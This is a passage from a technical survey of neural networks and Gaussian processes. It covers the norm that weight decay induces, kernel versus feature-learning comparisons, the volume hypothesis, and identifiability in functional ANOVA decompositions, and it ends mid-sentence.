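### Networks whose activations are Gaussian processes

A model can also combine the two ingredients by keeping trainable directions and letting a Gaussian process supply each activation. Gu (2026), in *GNet*, builds such networks. Each unit $j$ projects its input onto a learned direction $w_j$ and applies an unknown one-dimensional function with its own Gaussian process prior, usually with a Matérn kernel. With one layer, and once the directions are fixed, the whole model is a Gaussian process with kernel

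$$k(x,x') = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, c_j(w_j\cdot x,\; w_j\cdot x').$$

Fitting the model changes the directions, so this kernel adapts to the data, unlike the limiting kernels. Each unit depends on a one-dimensional quantity, which also makes computation fast. After sorting the projected values, Gu's algorithm multiplies a covariance matrix by a vector in time proportional to the number of data points $n$, while the direct method takes $n^2$ steps.

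Gu compared the function classes at equal numbers of layers and units. For ReLU, Softplus and other common activations, this model can approximate any function that an ordinary network of the same shape computes. The converse fails for one layer of ReLU units. For 64 units, Gu's example is a function that alternates between $-1$ and $1$ at 67 points along a line. The ReLU network has at most 64 kinks along that line, so it misses the function by at least 1 somewhere, but one Gaussian process unit represents it exactly. That unit needs a sum of 67 kernel terms, and the comparison counts units, not stored numbers. It therefore shows that this model gets its flexibility from individual units rather than from width, but not that either model needs fewer stored numbers.

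Learning the directions gives a statistical gain that a fixed kernel lacks. Suppose the true function is a sum of a fixed number of one-dimensional functions of Sobolev order $s$, each along its own direction in $p$-dimensional space. Gu proved that the expected squared error can then shrink like $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$, compared with the standard rate $n^{-2s/(2s+p)}$ for general functions of the same order. For $s = 2.5$ and $p = 10$, the exponents are $-0.83$ and $-0.33$. The proof assumes that training comes close enough to the best directions, but how close it comes is an open problem. In deeper networks, the lower layers can no longer be calculated exactly, so Gu describes each of their activations by its values at a few points (ten in all the numerical studies).

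## Which function is chosen when many fit the data

Many functions in a model's class can fit the same measurements about equally well. For a Gaussian process with zero prior mean, the choice among them has an exact form. With noise variance $s^2$, the posterior mean is the function that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2 + s^2\,\|f\|_k^2$$

over the whole RKHS. The first term measures the misfit and the second penalises functions with a large RKHS norm. As the noise variance goes to zero, the posterior mean becomes the function of smallest norm that passes through every measurement. A ReLU network trained with a penalty on its weights solves a problem of the same form, but with a different norm.

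### The norm behind a weight penalty

Engineers often use weight decay, which adds a small constant times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. Take a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, and let the penalty be $\tfrac12\sum_j (a_j^2 + w_j^2)$, with the biases left free. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes neither the product $a_j w_j$ nor the function, so training can lower the penalty by rescaling. The smallest penalty for the unit is $|a_j w_j|$, which is the size of the slope change at its kink.

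Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that with an unlimited number of units, the smallest penalty at which a network can represent $f$, or approximate it to any accuracy, is

$$\|f\|_{\text{net}} = \max\left(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\ \ |f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|\right).$$

The integral is the total change of slope, with each kink counted as the size of its jump in slope. The second term matters for functions such as $f(x) = x$, which has no bends but needs two units and has a penalty of 2. The penalty is 1 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, 2 for $|x|$ and 0 for constants. A finite network is enough, because $N+1$ units can reach the minimum on $N$ data points. The result does depend on leaving the biases unpenalized, and penalizing them would change it substantially.

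This norm differs from an RKHS norm because the hidden weights can change. If they are fixed and only the output weights are penalised, the penalty is proportional to $\sum_j a_j^2$. The sum is 1 if a single unit changes the slope by 1, but only $1/n$ if $n$ neighbouring units split the change equally, so the penalty favours gradual bends. When the hidden weights can change, the penalty is a sum of absolute values, and a sharp bend is penalised no more than a gradual one with the same total slope change.

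The rescaling argument fails for Softplus. A unit that computes the sharpened Softplus $\lambda^{-1}\log(1+e^{\lambda t})$ has incoming weight $\lambda$ and outgoing weight $1/\lambda$, so its weight penalty is 1 for $\lambda=1$ and about 50 for $\lambda=10$. The penalty therefore discourages sharp corners in a Softplus network, whereas in a ReLU network sharp corners add no extra penalty.

### Three points and a tent

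Consider the noise-free data $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$. Any function through these points has an average slope of 1 on $[0,1]$ and $-1$ on $[1,2]$, so its slope must change by at least 2 in total. The tent

$$f(x) = 1-|x-1| = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

achieves this minimum with two units. It is also the only function that does. With a total change of just 2, the slope can never exceed 1 or fall below $-1$, so it must equal 1 on all of $[0,1]$ and $-1$ on all of $[1,2]$. Any further bend outside $[0,2]$ would add to the cost.

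With the Brownian kernel $\min(x,x')$, the Gaussian process posterior mean minimises $\int f'(t)^2\,dt$ among functions that fit the data and satisfy $f(0)=0$. It is therefore a straight line between data points, which gives the same tent as the network on $[0,2]$. The two differ beyond the last data point. Any nonzero slope there would increase the integral, so the Gaussian process mean stays at 0. The network's penalty counts only changes of slope, so its function continues downward and reaches $-1$ at $x=3$, where the Gaussian process has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To level off at $x=2$, the network would need another slope change of 1, which would raise its penalty from 2 to 3.

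The two penalties also treat noise differently, because a sum of absolute values can remove a unit completely, while a sum of squares only shrinks it. Suppose the network minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda\|f\|_{\text{net}}$. By symmetry, we can look for a tent with height $p$ at the outer points and $q$ in the middle, for which $\|f\|_{\text{net}} = 2(q-p)$. Minimising $2p^2 + (q-1)^2 + 2\lambda(q-p)$ gives $p = \lambda/2$ and $q = 1-\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ the fitted heights are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. At $\lambda = 2/3$ all three reach $1/3$, and for any larger $\lambda$ the best fit is the constant $1/3$, with no hidden units. The Brownian Gaussian process fit with $s^2 = 2/3$ still has a bend, with heights 0, 0.48 and 0.19, and no amount of noise removes the bend entirely.

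### When the norm leaves a tie

The tent is unusual because no other function that fits its data has as small a penalty. In the earlier example, with measurements 1 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$, the functions $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $2-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ both fit exactly and both have the smallest possible penalty, 1. At $x=3$ they predict 4 and 2, respectively. Their weighted averages also fit exactly with penalty 1, so minimizing the penalty allows any prediction from 2 to 4 there.

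Tied functions can also differ between data points. Any function through $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$ needs a total slope change of at least 2. Three functions that achieve this minimum are the broken line through the points, with kinks at 1 and 2, the single unit $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.5)$, and a smooth curve that equals $(x-1)^2$ between 1 and 2 and is linear elsewhere. Their values at $x=1.5$ are 0.5, 0 and 0.25.

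Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with ReLU networks of 20 and 100 hidden units and a very small weight penalty. Both networks reached the optimal cost of 4.35 but learned different functions. The penalty alone therefore does not determine what a ReLU network predicts. When several functions have the same optimal cost, the starting weights and the training algorithm determine which one the network learns. A Gaussian process posterior mean is unique because the squared RKHS norm is strictly convex.

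### Several inputs

With $d$ inputs, the rescaling argument again lets us give every hidden unit an incoming weight vector of length 1 and penalise only the absolute values of the output weights. A wide network then becomes an integral over all directions $w$ and offsets $b$, and its cost is the total absolute output weight. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, expressed this cost directly in terms of the function. For smooth functions and odd $d$, and with one unpenalised linear unit added to the network, it is proportional to

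$$\int\!\!\int \left|\,\partial_b^{\,d+1}\, \mathcal{R}f(w,b)\right| dw\,db,$$

where the Radon transform $\mathcal{R}f(w,b)$ is the integral of $f$ over the hyperplane $w\cdot x = b$. A single ReLU unit has its crease along one hyperplane, so it contributes at a single pair $(w,b)$ and its reverse.

No kernel has this quantity as its RKHS norm. An RKHS norm comes from an inner product, so it must satisfy $\|f+g\|^2+\|f-g\|^2 = 2\|f\|^2+2\|g\|^2$. With one input, this quantity is 2 for both $|x|$ and $|x-1|$, and 4 for both their sum and their difference, so the left side is 32 and the right side is 16.

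The network norm does have a close connection to kernels. Choose a probability distribution $p$ over hidden units and define the kernel $k_p(x,x')$ as the average of $\sigma_u(x)\sigma_u(x')$ over units $u$ drawn from $p$. Each $p$ gives one RKHS, which contains the functions $f = \int c(u)\,\sigma_u\,dp(u)$ with a finite norm

$$\|f\|_{p} = \min_{c}\left(\int c(u)^2\,dp(u)\right)^{1/2}.$$

The network norm of the same function is at most $\int |c(u)|\,dp(u)$, which never exceeds the square root above. The integral equals the square root when $|c|$ is constant, which means $p$ gives each unit a probability proportional to the size of its output weight. The network norm is therefore the smallest RKHS norm over all choices of $p$, and the functions with finite network norm are the union of all these RKHSs. Many authors call this union a Barron space, after Andrew Barron.

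For the tent, the best $p$ gives probability $\tfrac12$ to each of the two units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, and the norm under that kernel is 2. If we fix a $p$ that is uniform over 1,000 different units including these two, each of the two needs $c=-1000$ and the norm is $\sqrt{2{,}000} \approx 44.7$. The norm of the same function is larger because the kernel fixed in advance puts almost all of its probability on units that the function does not use.

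The waste grows with the number of inputs. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ has norm 1 for the network however many other inputs there are. A wide random network's kernel is the same in every direction, so its units are spread over the whole sphere. With two inputs, one random direction in six lies within 30 degrees of the $x_1$ direction, but with ten inputs only about one in 3,500 does. Under both wide-network ReLU kernels, the norm of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ is infinite. A main effect is a function of this kind because it depends on a single input.

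The network norm is also infinite for some functions. Ongie and colleagues proved that with two or more inputs and one hidden layer, a typical piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region has infinite norm, even though it is easy to draw. They also gave a function of two inputs that a network with two hidden layers represents with a small norm, but that a network with one hidden layer cannot represent with any finite norm. With one hidden layer, the norm is finite for any smooth function whose derivatives up to order $d+1$ have finite integrals in absolute value.

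Parhi and Nowak (2020) proved in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* that the problem of fitting data under this norm, posed over the whole function space, has solutions that are networks with finitely many units in one hidden layer. Similarly, a Gaussian process's posterior mean is a sum of one kernel function per data point. The kernel functions are centered at the data inputs, whereas training chooses the directions and offsets of the network's units.

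### The gap with the squared exponential RKHS

On a bounded region, every function in the squared exponential kernel's RKHS also has a finite network norm. With one input and $\sigma_f=\ell=1$, the reproducing property gives $|f''(x)| \le \sqrt3\,\|f\|_k$ and $|f'(x)| \le \|f\|_k$ at every $x$. If $f$ continues as a straight line outside an interval of length $T$, its network norm is therefore at most $\max(\sqrt3\,T,\,2)\,\|f\|_k$. The converse fails, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has network norm 1 but is not in the RKHS.

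Kumar, Parhi and Belkin (2025), in *A Gap Between the Gaussian RKHS and Neural Networks*, proved that the inclusion breaks down on the whole space when the number of inputs is odd. The bound above already hints at why, since it grows with $T$. Their construction places kernel bumps ever farther out, with heights that shrink slowly. With one input, take

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac1n\, e^{-(x-10n)^2/2}.$$

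The bumps barely overlap, so the squared RKHS norm is almost exactly $\sum 1/n^2 = 1.64$. The slope of a single bump of height 1 rises to 0.61, falls to $-0.61$ and returns to 0, a total change of 2.43, which is the bump's network norm. Each bump's network norm is proportional to its height, and adding them gives $2.43\sum 1/n$, which is infinite.

With more inputs, a bump bends in every direction, so Kumar and colleagues had to control all directions at once. They placed the bumps' centres so that the centres' projections stay well separated along every direction within 30 degrees of a given line. The cost from these directions alone then diverges.

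The result concerns functions that extend without limit. In the example, the first thousand bumps reach out to $x=10{,}000$ and have a norm of about 18 in the network space. On the bounded ranges where people fit regression models, the network space strictly contains the squared exponential RKHS. Kumar and colleagues describe the failure of this inclusion on the whole space as an advantage for kernels, since a kernel machine can easily represent such a function and no network with bounded weights can. A network can still approximate the function closely on any bounded region.

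### Learning the kernel from the data

The network norm is a minimum over kernels, so training a network with free hidden weights amounts to both choosing a kernel and fitting the data with it. Researchers call this feature learning, and the features are the functions the hidden units compute. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, pointed out that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with the usual scaling cannot learn features, because its kernel is fixed.

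The order of the limits matters. In the Gaussian process limit, the width goes to infinity while the number of data points stays fixed. The *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning instead let both grow at the same rate. Märtens and Yau had about eight data points per hidden unit, so the first limit may not describe their networks.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, studied very wide networks with the mean-field scaling, under which the hidden weights still change during training. They derived two limits, one for training with weight decay and one for Bayesian sampling of the weights. In both, the final prediction for regression has the kernel form $\sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i)$, but $K$ depends on the measurements as well as on the architecture. They then trained a network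 with 5,000 hidden units on 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Its predictions on new images closely matched those of the adapted kernel only when it was trained with weight decay. The adapted kernels had a lower test error than fixed kernels on benchmark data.

Weight decay has a different meaning in the two settings. In the tangent-kernel limit, ordinary kernel regression with noise corresponds to penalising how far the weights move from their starting values. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the standard penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero, selects the same function only if the weights also start at zero. It adds that the equivalence between training, regularisation and Bayesian inference breaks down once the features change. A network trained with weight decay is therefore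 not equivalent to a Gaussian process posterior, even when it is wide.

The gain from adapting the kernel is easiest to see for single-index functions, which depend on the input only through one projection $w\cdot x$. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) analysed two models that predict from examples in their input. The first compares examples through a fixed set of features and needs about $d^k$ of them to recover the degree-$k$ part of the function, where $d$ is the input dimension. The second learns features and needs a number proportional to $d$ for all degrees together. With $d=100$ and a cubic part, the first needs on the order of a million examples, while the second needs a multiple of a hundred. However, more examples always improve the first model's predictions but can harm the second's.

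Proofs of this kind usually assume a particular input distribution, such as independent Gaussians. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) proves a separation that holds for every input distribution. But learned features are not always better. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies one training step in these networks. It found a range of signal-to-noise ratios in which feature learning provably beats every ridge regression on the original features, and other conditions under which it does worse.

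### Trained networks against their kernel limits

In the first large comparison, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed exact kernel predictions for the infinitely wide versions of the same architectures. The fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had eight layers of 512 channels. Their last step either flattened the image into one vector or averaged over all positions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The finite networks used small learning rates and no weight decay, and each ensemble averages 64 networks with different starting weights.

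| Architecture | One network | Ensemble | Random-network kernel | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.6 | 58.1 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| Convolutional, averaged | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.0 | 77.0 |

For the first two architectures, a single network does much worse than the kernels, but averaging an ensemble of networks closes the gap. Most of the disadvantage therefore comes from the random starting weights, which do not affect a kernel's mean prediction. Only the third architecture beats its own kernel, and its ensemble does so by at least six points. The differences between architectures are much larger than those between an ensemble and its kernel.

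Ordinary training practice moves networks away from their kernels. Lee and colleagues trained a flattened convolutional network with the weight scaling used in tangent-kernel theory. Combining weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping raised its accuracy from 60.7 to 77.5 per cent, more than ten points above the kernels. The same combination gave about 55 per cent for the fully connected network, still below the kernels.

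Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, chose tasks for which theory predicts a large gap between a network and its tangent kernel. One was a staircase function, in which each term multiplies the previous one by another input, as in $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. The other was a multi-index function, which depends on a few projections of the input. On both tasks, the network and the kernel performed similarly up to about 1,000 training examples, after which the network's error fell below the kernel's by orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, their learning curves stayed close until about 10,000 examples.

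Göring and colleagues also tested whether the amount of change in a network's features predicts the benefit. They measured how far the tangent kernel moved during training, once with the true labels and once with randomly shuffled labels, from which a network can learn nothing useful about new inputs. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel moved about as much in both cases. On staircase functions it moved by different amounts, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference and hardly changed the test error. So showing that a network has left the kernel regime does not show that its predictions are better, or even very different.

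### Architecture or training

A network's preference for some functions could come from its architecture or from gradient descent. One way to separate the two is guess-and-check, which means drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. This involves no gradient descent, so any remaining preference comes from the architecture and the distribution of the weights. The volume hypothesis is that guess-and-check generalises about as well as gradient descent, because weights that generalise well fill most of the volume of weights that fit the data.

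Drawing random weights until a network fits the data would take far too long for most data sets, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used the Gaussian process limit to estimate which functions this would find. They used stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of data at each step, to train a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They did this a million times on 10,000 images from the MNIST collection, and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process posterior. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so about $10^{30}$ functions were possible. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7 per cent of the gradient descent runs and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian process samples. The average test error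 was 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

The agreement is strong, but the test could not have detected some disagreements. With 10,000 examples of an easy task, any good method labels most of the 100 test images correctly, and the comparison ignores how the functions behave on other inputs. The network was also wide enough to be near its Gaussian process limit. Mingard and colleagues found that the tangent kernel, which is supposed to describe gradient descent, missed functions that about a third of the gradient descent runs produced.

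In a follow-up, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the prior by moving networks between an ordered regime and a chaotic one, in which small changes in the input grow from layer to layer. They used the resulting prior to accurately predict which Boolean functions trained networks would learn. They attributed good generalisation to a prior that favours simple functions just strongly enough to offset the exponentially larger number of complicated ones.

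Studies that guessed weights at random until the network fit the training data disagree about how well such networks generalise. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that they generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that gradient descent did better, and attributed the earlier result to the choice of initialisation and loss. In their experiments, widening the network helped only under gradient descent, so they attributed that benefit to training. Extra depth hurt both methods about equally, so they attributed that effect to the architecture. They could use at most 32 training examples, because guessing weights that perfectly fit more takes too long.

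Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples by replacing guessing with a random walk. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The walk flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They used its record of visits to calculate how many weight settings have each combination. They took the accuracy of a random network to be the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training data perfectly. The longest run took 645 hours. The table shows the smallest network's test accuracies, in per cent, for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

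| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion, random | Fashion, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap between random and trained networks shrinks from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues concluded that training matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias dominates as data accumulate. The ratio of error rates on MNIST supports this less clearly, because random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio did fall, from 1.7 to 1.4. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

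A related measurement uses "poisoned" networks, which fit the training data and also extra examples with wrong labels. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), they occupy a much smaller volume than networks that generalise well, which would explain why ordinary training never finds them. This supports the volume hypothesis only as an explanation of why training avoids very bad solutions.

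Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on the network's shape. They studied matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of weight matrices and the task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements. For linear, tanh and other odd activations, guess-and-check gets worse as the width grows, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data.

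The Gaussian process limit explains this in the linear case. As the hidden layer gets wider, the entries of the product of the random weight matrices approach independent Gaussian variables. Suppose three entries of a $2\times2$ matrix are known to equal 1. The lowest-rank matrix that fits has 1 as its fourth entry, but under the limiting prior the three known entries give no information about the fourth, which remains random with mean zero. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends towards low-rank solutions, and earlier work proved that it recovers the matrix under suitable conditions.

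Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that for linear networks with normalised Gaussian weights, guess-and-check improves as layers are added and becomes perfect in the limit of infinite depth. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth.

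## Why a function can be split into parts in many ways

With $d$ inputs, the functional ANOVA decomposition has one component for every subset $S$ of the inputs,

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}} f_S(x_S),$$

where $x_S$ lists the inputs in $S$ and the component for the empty set is a constant. Ten inputs give 1,024 components, so analysts usually keep only the constant, the main effects and the pairwise interactions, which leaves 56.

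The formula alone does not determine the components. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give this example:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 \;=\; -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2+2).$$

The main effect of $x_1$ rises on the left and falls on the right, yet both sides have the same value at every input. For two inputs $z$ and $c$ we can write down every alternative. Pick any functions $g(z)$ and $h(c)$ and shift them between components:

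$$f = f_0 + \big(f_z + g\big) + \big(f_c + h\big) + \big(f_{zc} - g - h\big).$$

Apart from shifts of the constant, every split of $f$ has this form. The example above uses $g = -2x_1$ and $h = 0$.

Restricting the components to a simple formula does not help. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, consider the regression model $a + bx_1 + cx_2 + dx_1x_2$, whose four coefficients are unique. With $a=0$ and $b=c=d=1$ it gives $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ again, and for any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ this function also equals

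$$(1+\beta)\,x_1 + (1+\alpha)\,x_2 + (x_1-\alpha)(x_2-\beta) - \alpha\beta.$$

If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance when $\alpha=\beta=0$, and for all of it when $\alpha=\beta=-1$, because the main effects vanish. The same thing happens with yes/no inputs. Since $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2)$, a model with only an AND interaction can also be written as two main effects and a negative OR interaction.

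### The overlap argument

Märtens and Yau explain the ambiguity by comparing the functions each network can represent. An interaction network computes a main effect when its first-layer weights on the other input are zero. So if the two networks have the same depth and widths, the interaction network can represent every function the main-effect network can, as well as some it cannot.

Variation can move freely between the two networks if the function has no interaction, but this need not hold in general. For $f = f_z + f_c$, rescaling the output weights lets the main-effect network compute $t f_z$ and the interaction network compute $(1-t)f_z$, for any $t$ between 0 and 1. All these choices have the same training error.

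A real interaction makes it harder to move a main effect into the interaction network. If all 64 units of that network already depend on both inputs, adding a main effect exactly can take up to 64 more units. This is why the earlier count of independent directions for the three ReLU networks subtracted only 2, for the duplicated constants. The interaction network can still approximately represent part of a main effect, and with noisy data the loss in fit may be too small to matter.

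Märtens and colleagues made the corresponding argument for Gaussian processes, arguing that the support of the interaction prior contains the supports of the main effects and the constant. That is correct for the squared exponential kernel, but the RKHS of its interaction contains no nonzero main effect. The posterior mean of each component is also given by a fixed formula applied to the data, so a Gaussian process always returns exactly one split. But this split depends heavily on the kernel's parameters.

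The five-term function that imitates the constant 1 on $[-1,1]$, with a squared norm of 2.46, makes this concrete. Suppose a fraction $t$ of a main effect $g(z)$ goes to $f_z$, whose kernel has variance $\sigma_z^2$, and the rest goes to the interaction, whose kernel has variance $\sigma_{zc}^2$. The penalty is

$$\|g\|_k^2\left(\frac{t^2}{\sigma_z^2} + \frac{2.46\,(1-t)^2}{\sigma_{zc}^2}\right), \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad t = \frac{2.46\,\sigma_z^2}{2.46\,\sigma_z^2+\sigma_{zc}^2}.$$

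With equal variances, $f_z$ contains 71 per cent of the main effect. With an interaction variance ten times larger, it contains only 20 per cent, although the fitted function is practically the same. For some other kernels the overlap is exact. The RKHS of the kernel $e^{-r/\ell}$ contains the constants (Durrande, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2011, *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis*), so the RKHS of a product of such kernels contains main effects.

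This ambiguity affects fitted models. Märtens and colleagues generated synthetic data with a main effect for the covariate, but their unconstrained Gaussian process split had no such effect and put almost all the variation in the interaction. Märtens and Yau generated 25 features with known variance shares, and their unconstrained networks did not recover the shares.

Park and colleagues measured how much the fitted components change when the training data and starting weights change. With pairwise interactions, two kinds of unconstrained network were less stable than a constrained one on all nine data sets. On California house prices, the unconstrained networks scored 0.071 and 0.075 and the constrained one scored 0.035, where lower is more stable. The unconstrained networks were also less stable on eight of the nine data sets when the models had only main effects. Overlap between main effects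 and interactions therefore cannot fully explain the instability, because without interactions only constants can move between components unless the inputs are closely related.

### The sum-to-zero constraint

Let $z$ and $c$ be independent, and let $\mathbb{E}_z$ and $\mathbb{E}_c$ denote averages over their distributions. The sum-to-zero constraint requires

$$\mathbb{E}_z f_z = 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_c f_c = 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_z f_{zc}(z,c) = 0 \text{ for every } c,\qquad \mathbb{E}_c f_{zc}(z,c) = 0 \text{ for every } z.$$

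Even if the interaction had to average to zero overall, the main effect of $x_2$ in Lengerich and colleagues' formula could have any slope, because $(x_1-\alpha)x_2$ has mean zero for every $\alpha$ when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

The constraint leaves exactly one split. Averaging $f = f_0 + f_z + f_c + f_{zc}$ over both inputs removes everything except $f_0$, and averaging over $c$ alone leaves $f_0 + f_z(z)$. Hence

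$$f_0 = \mathbb{E}_z\mathbb{E}_c f,\qquad f_z = \mathbb{E}_c f - f_0,\qquad f_c = \mathbb{E}_z f - f_0,\qquad f_{zc} = f - f_0 - f_z - f_c.$$

Only $f$ appears on the right-hand sides, so there can be at most one split. These four functions also satisfy the constraint. For instance, averaging $f_{zc}$ over $c$ gives $(f_0+f_z) - f_0 - f_z - 0 = 0$. For more inputs, the components come from the same averages with alternating signs, which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trace back in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* to Wassily Hoeffding's work of 1948:

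$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_T = x_T\big].$$

The classes also no longer overlap. A nonzero function $g(z)$ cannot be an allowed interaction, because its average over $c$ would have to be zero, and that average is $g(z)$ itself.

The components are orthogonal as well. Because the inputs are independent, the average over both is an average over one followed by an average over the other, and so

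$$\mathbb{E}[f_z f_{zc}] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z(z)\;\mathbb{E}_c f_{zc}(z,c)\big] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_z f_c] = \mathbb{E}_z[f_z]\;\mathbb{E}_c[f_c] = 0,$$

and likewise for $f_c$ and $f_{zc}$. All cross terms in the variance therefore vanish:

$$\operatorname{Var} f = \operatorname{Var} f_z + \operatorname{Var} f_c + \operatorname{Var} f_{zc}.$$

Dividing each term's variance by the total variance gives the Sobol indices, which add up to 1. For $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ with both inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$, the variances are $1/3$, $1/3$ and $1/9$, and the indices are 43, 43 and 14 per cent. In the alternative split, the "interaction" $x_1(x_2+2)$ alone has variance $13/9$, almost twice the variance of the whole function, so this variance is not a share of the total.

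The interaction $f_{zc}$ is orthogonal to every function of a single input, so $f_0+f_z+f_c$ is the closest additive function to $f$ in $L^2$ distance and the interaction is the remainder. Other rules would also make the split unique, but requiring this orthogonality gives the interaction the smallest possible variance.

Lengerich and colleagues show the effect of the rule in a tree-based model of California house prices. Before they applied it, the interaction of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Applying the rule moved the averages of the interaction into the main effects, which removed the peak in the ocean without changing any prediction.

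### The answer depends on the input distribution

The averages in the constraint need a distribution over the inputs. For $f = x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ and independent inputs with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the formulas above give

$$f_1 = (1+m_2)(x_1-m_1),\qquad f_2 = (1+m_1)(x_2-m_2),\qquad f_{12} = (x_1-m_1)(x_2-m_2).$$

The main effect of $x_1$ thus depends on the distribution of $x_2$. In the table, $x_1$ is always uniform on $[-1,1]$ and only the range of $x_2$ changes.

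| $x_2$ uniform on | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Variance shares: $x_1$, $x_2$, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1,1]$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 43%, 43%, 14% |
| $[-2,0]$ | none | $x_2+1$ | 0%, 75%, 25% |
| $[-3,-1]$ | $-x_1$ | $x_2+2$ | 43%, 43%, 14% |

The last row is the rival split from the start of this section, up to a constant. The constraint gives that split when $x_2$ is centred on $-2$, but not when it is centred on 0. If the distribution is concentrated at a single point, the constraint makes each component zero whenever one of its inputs is at its reference value. Statisticians use this rule when they measure the effects of a category against a baseline group.

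Park, Kong and Kim state in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) that the decomposition depends on the input distribution, and they choose the distribution of the observed data. Märtens and Yau use plain integrals over an interval, which is equivalent to assuming independent uniform inputs. This matches their synthetic comparison with a Gaussian process, where they drew both inputs uniformly from $[-2,2]$. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) examines the case where an analyst has several plausible distributions, each giving its own decomposition, and no way to weigh them.

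The choice of distribution can matter in real data. Lengerich and colleagues applied the constraint with uniform weights, with the observed frequencies and with a mixture of the two. In models of the COMPAS score, which courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, the strength of the main effects varied considerably between the three. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for age barely changed when the model had been trained to fit main effects first. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that had many interactions with other variables, changed shape with the distribution.

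The choice also affects other explanations of a model. An input's SHAP value is a widely used measure of its contribution to a single prediction. When the inputs are independent, this value equals the input's main effect plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in.

### Inputs that depend on each other

The proofs of uniqueness and orthogonality used independence. Applying the formulas to dependent inputs anyway, with conditional averages, can create interactions where there are none. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives the example of $f = \beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with standard Gaussian inputs of correlation $\rho$. The formulas return

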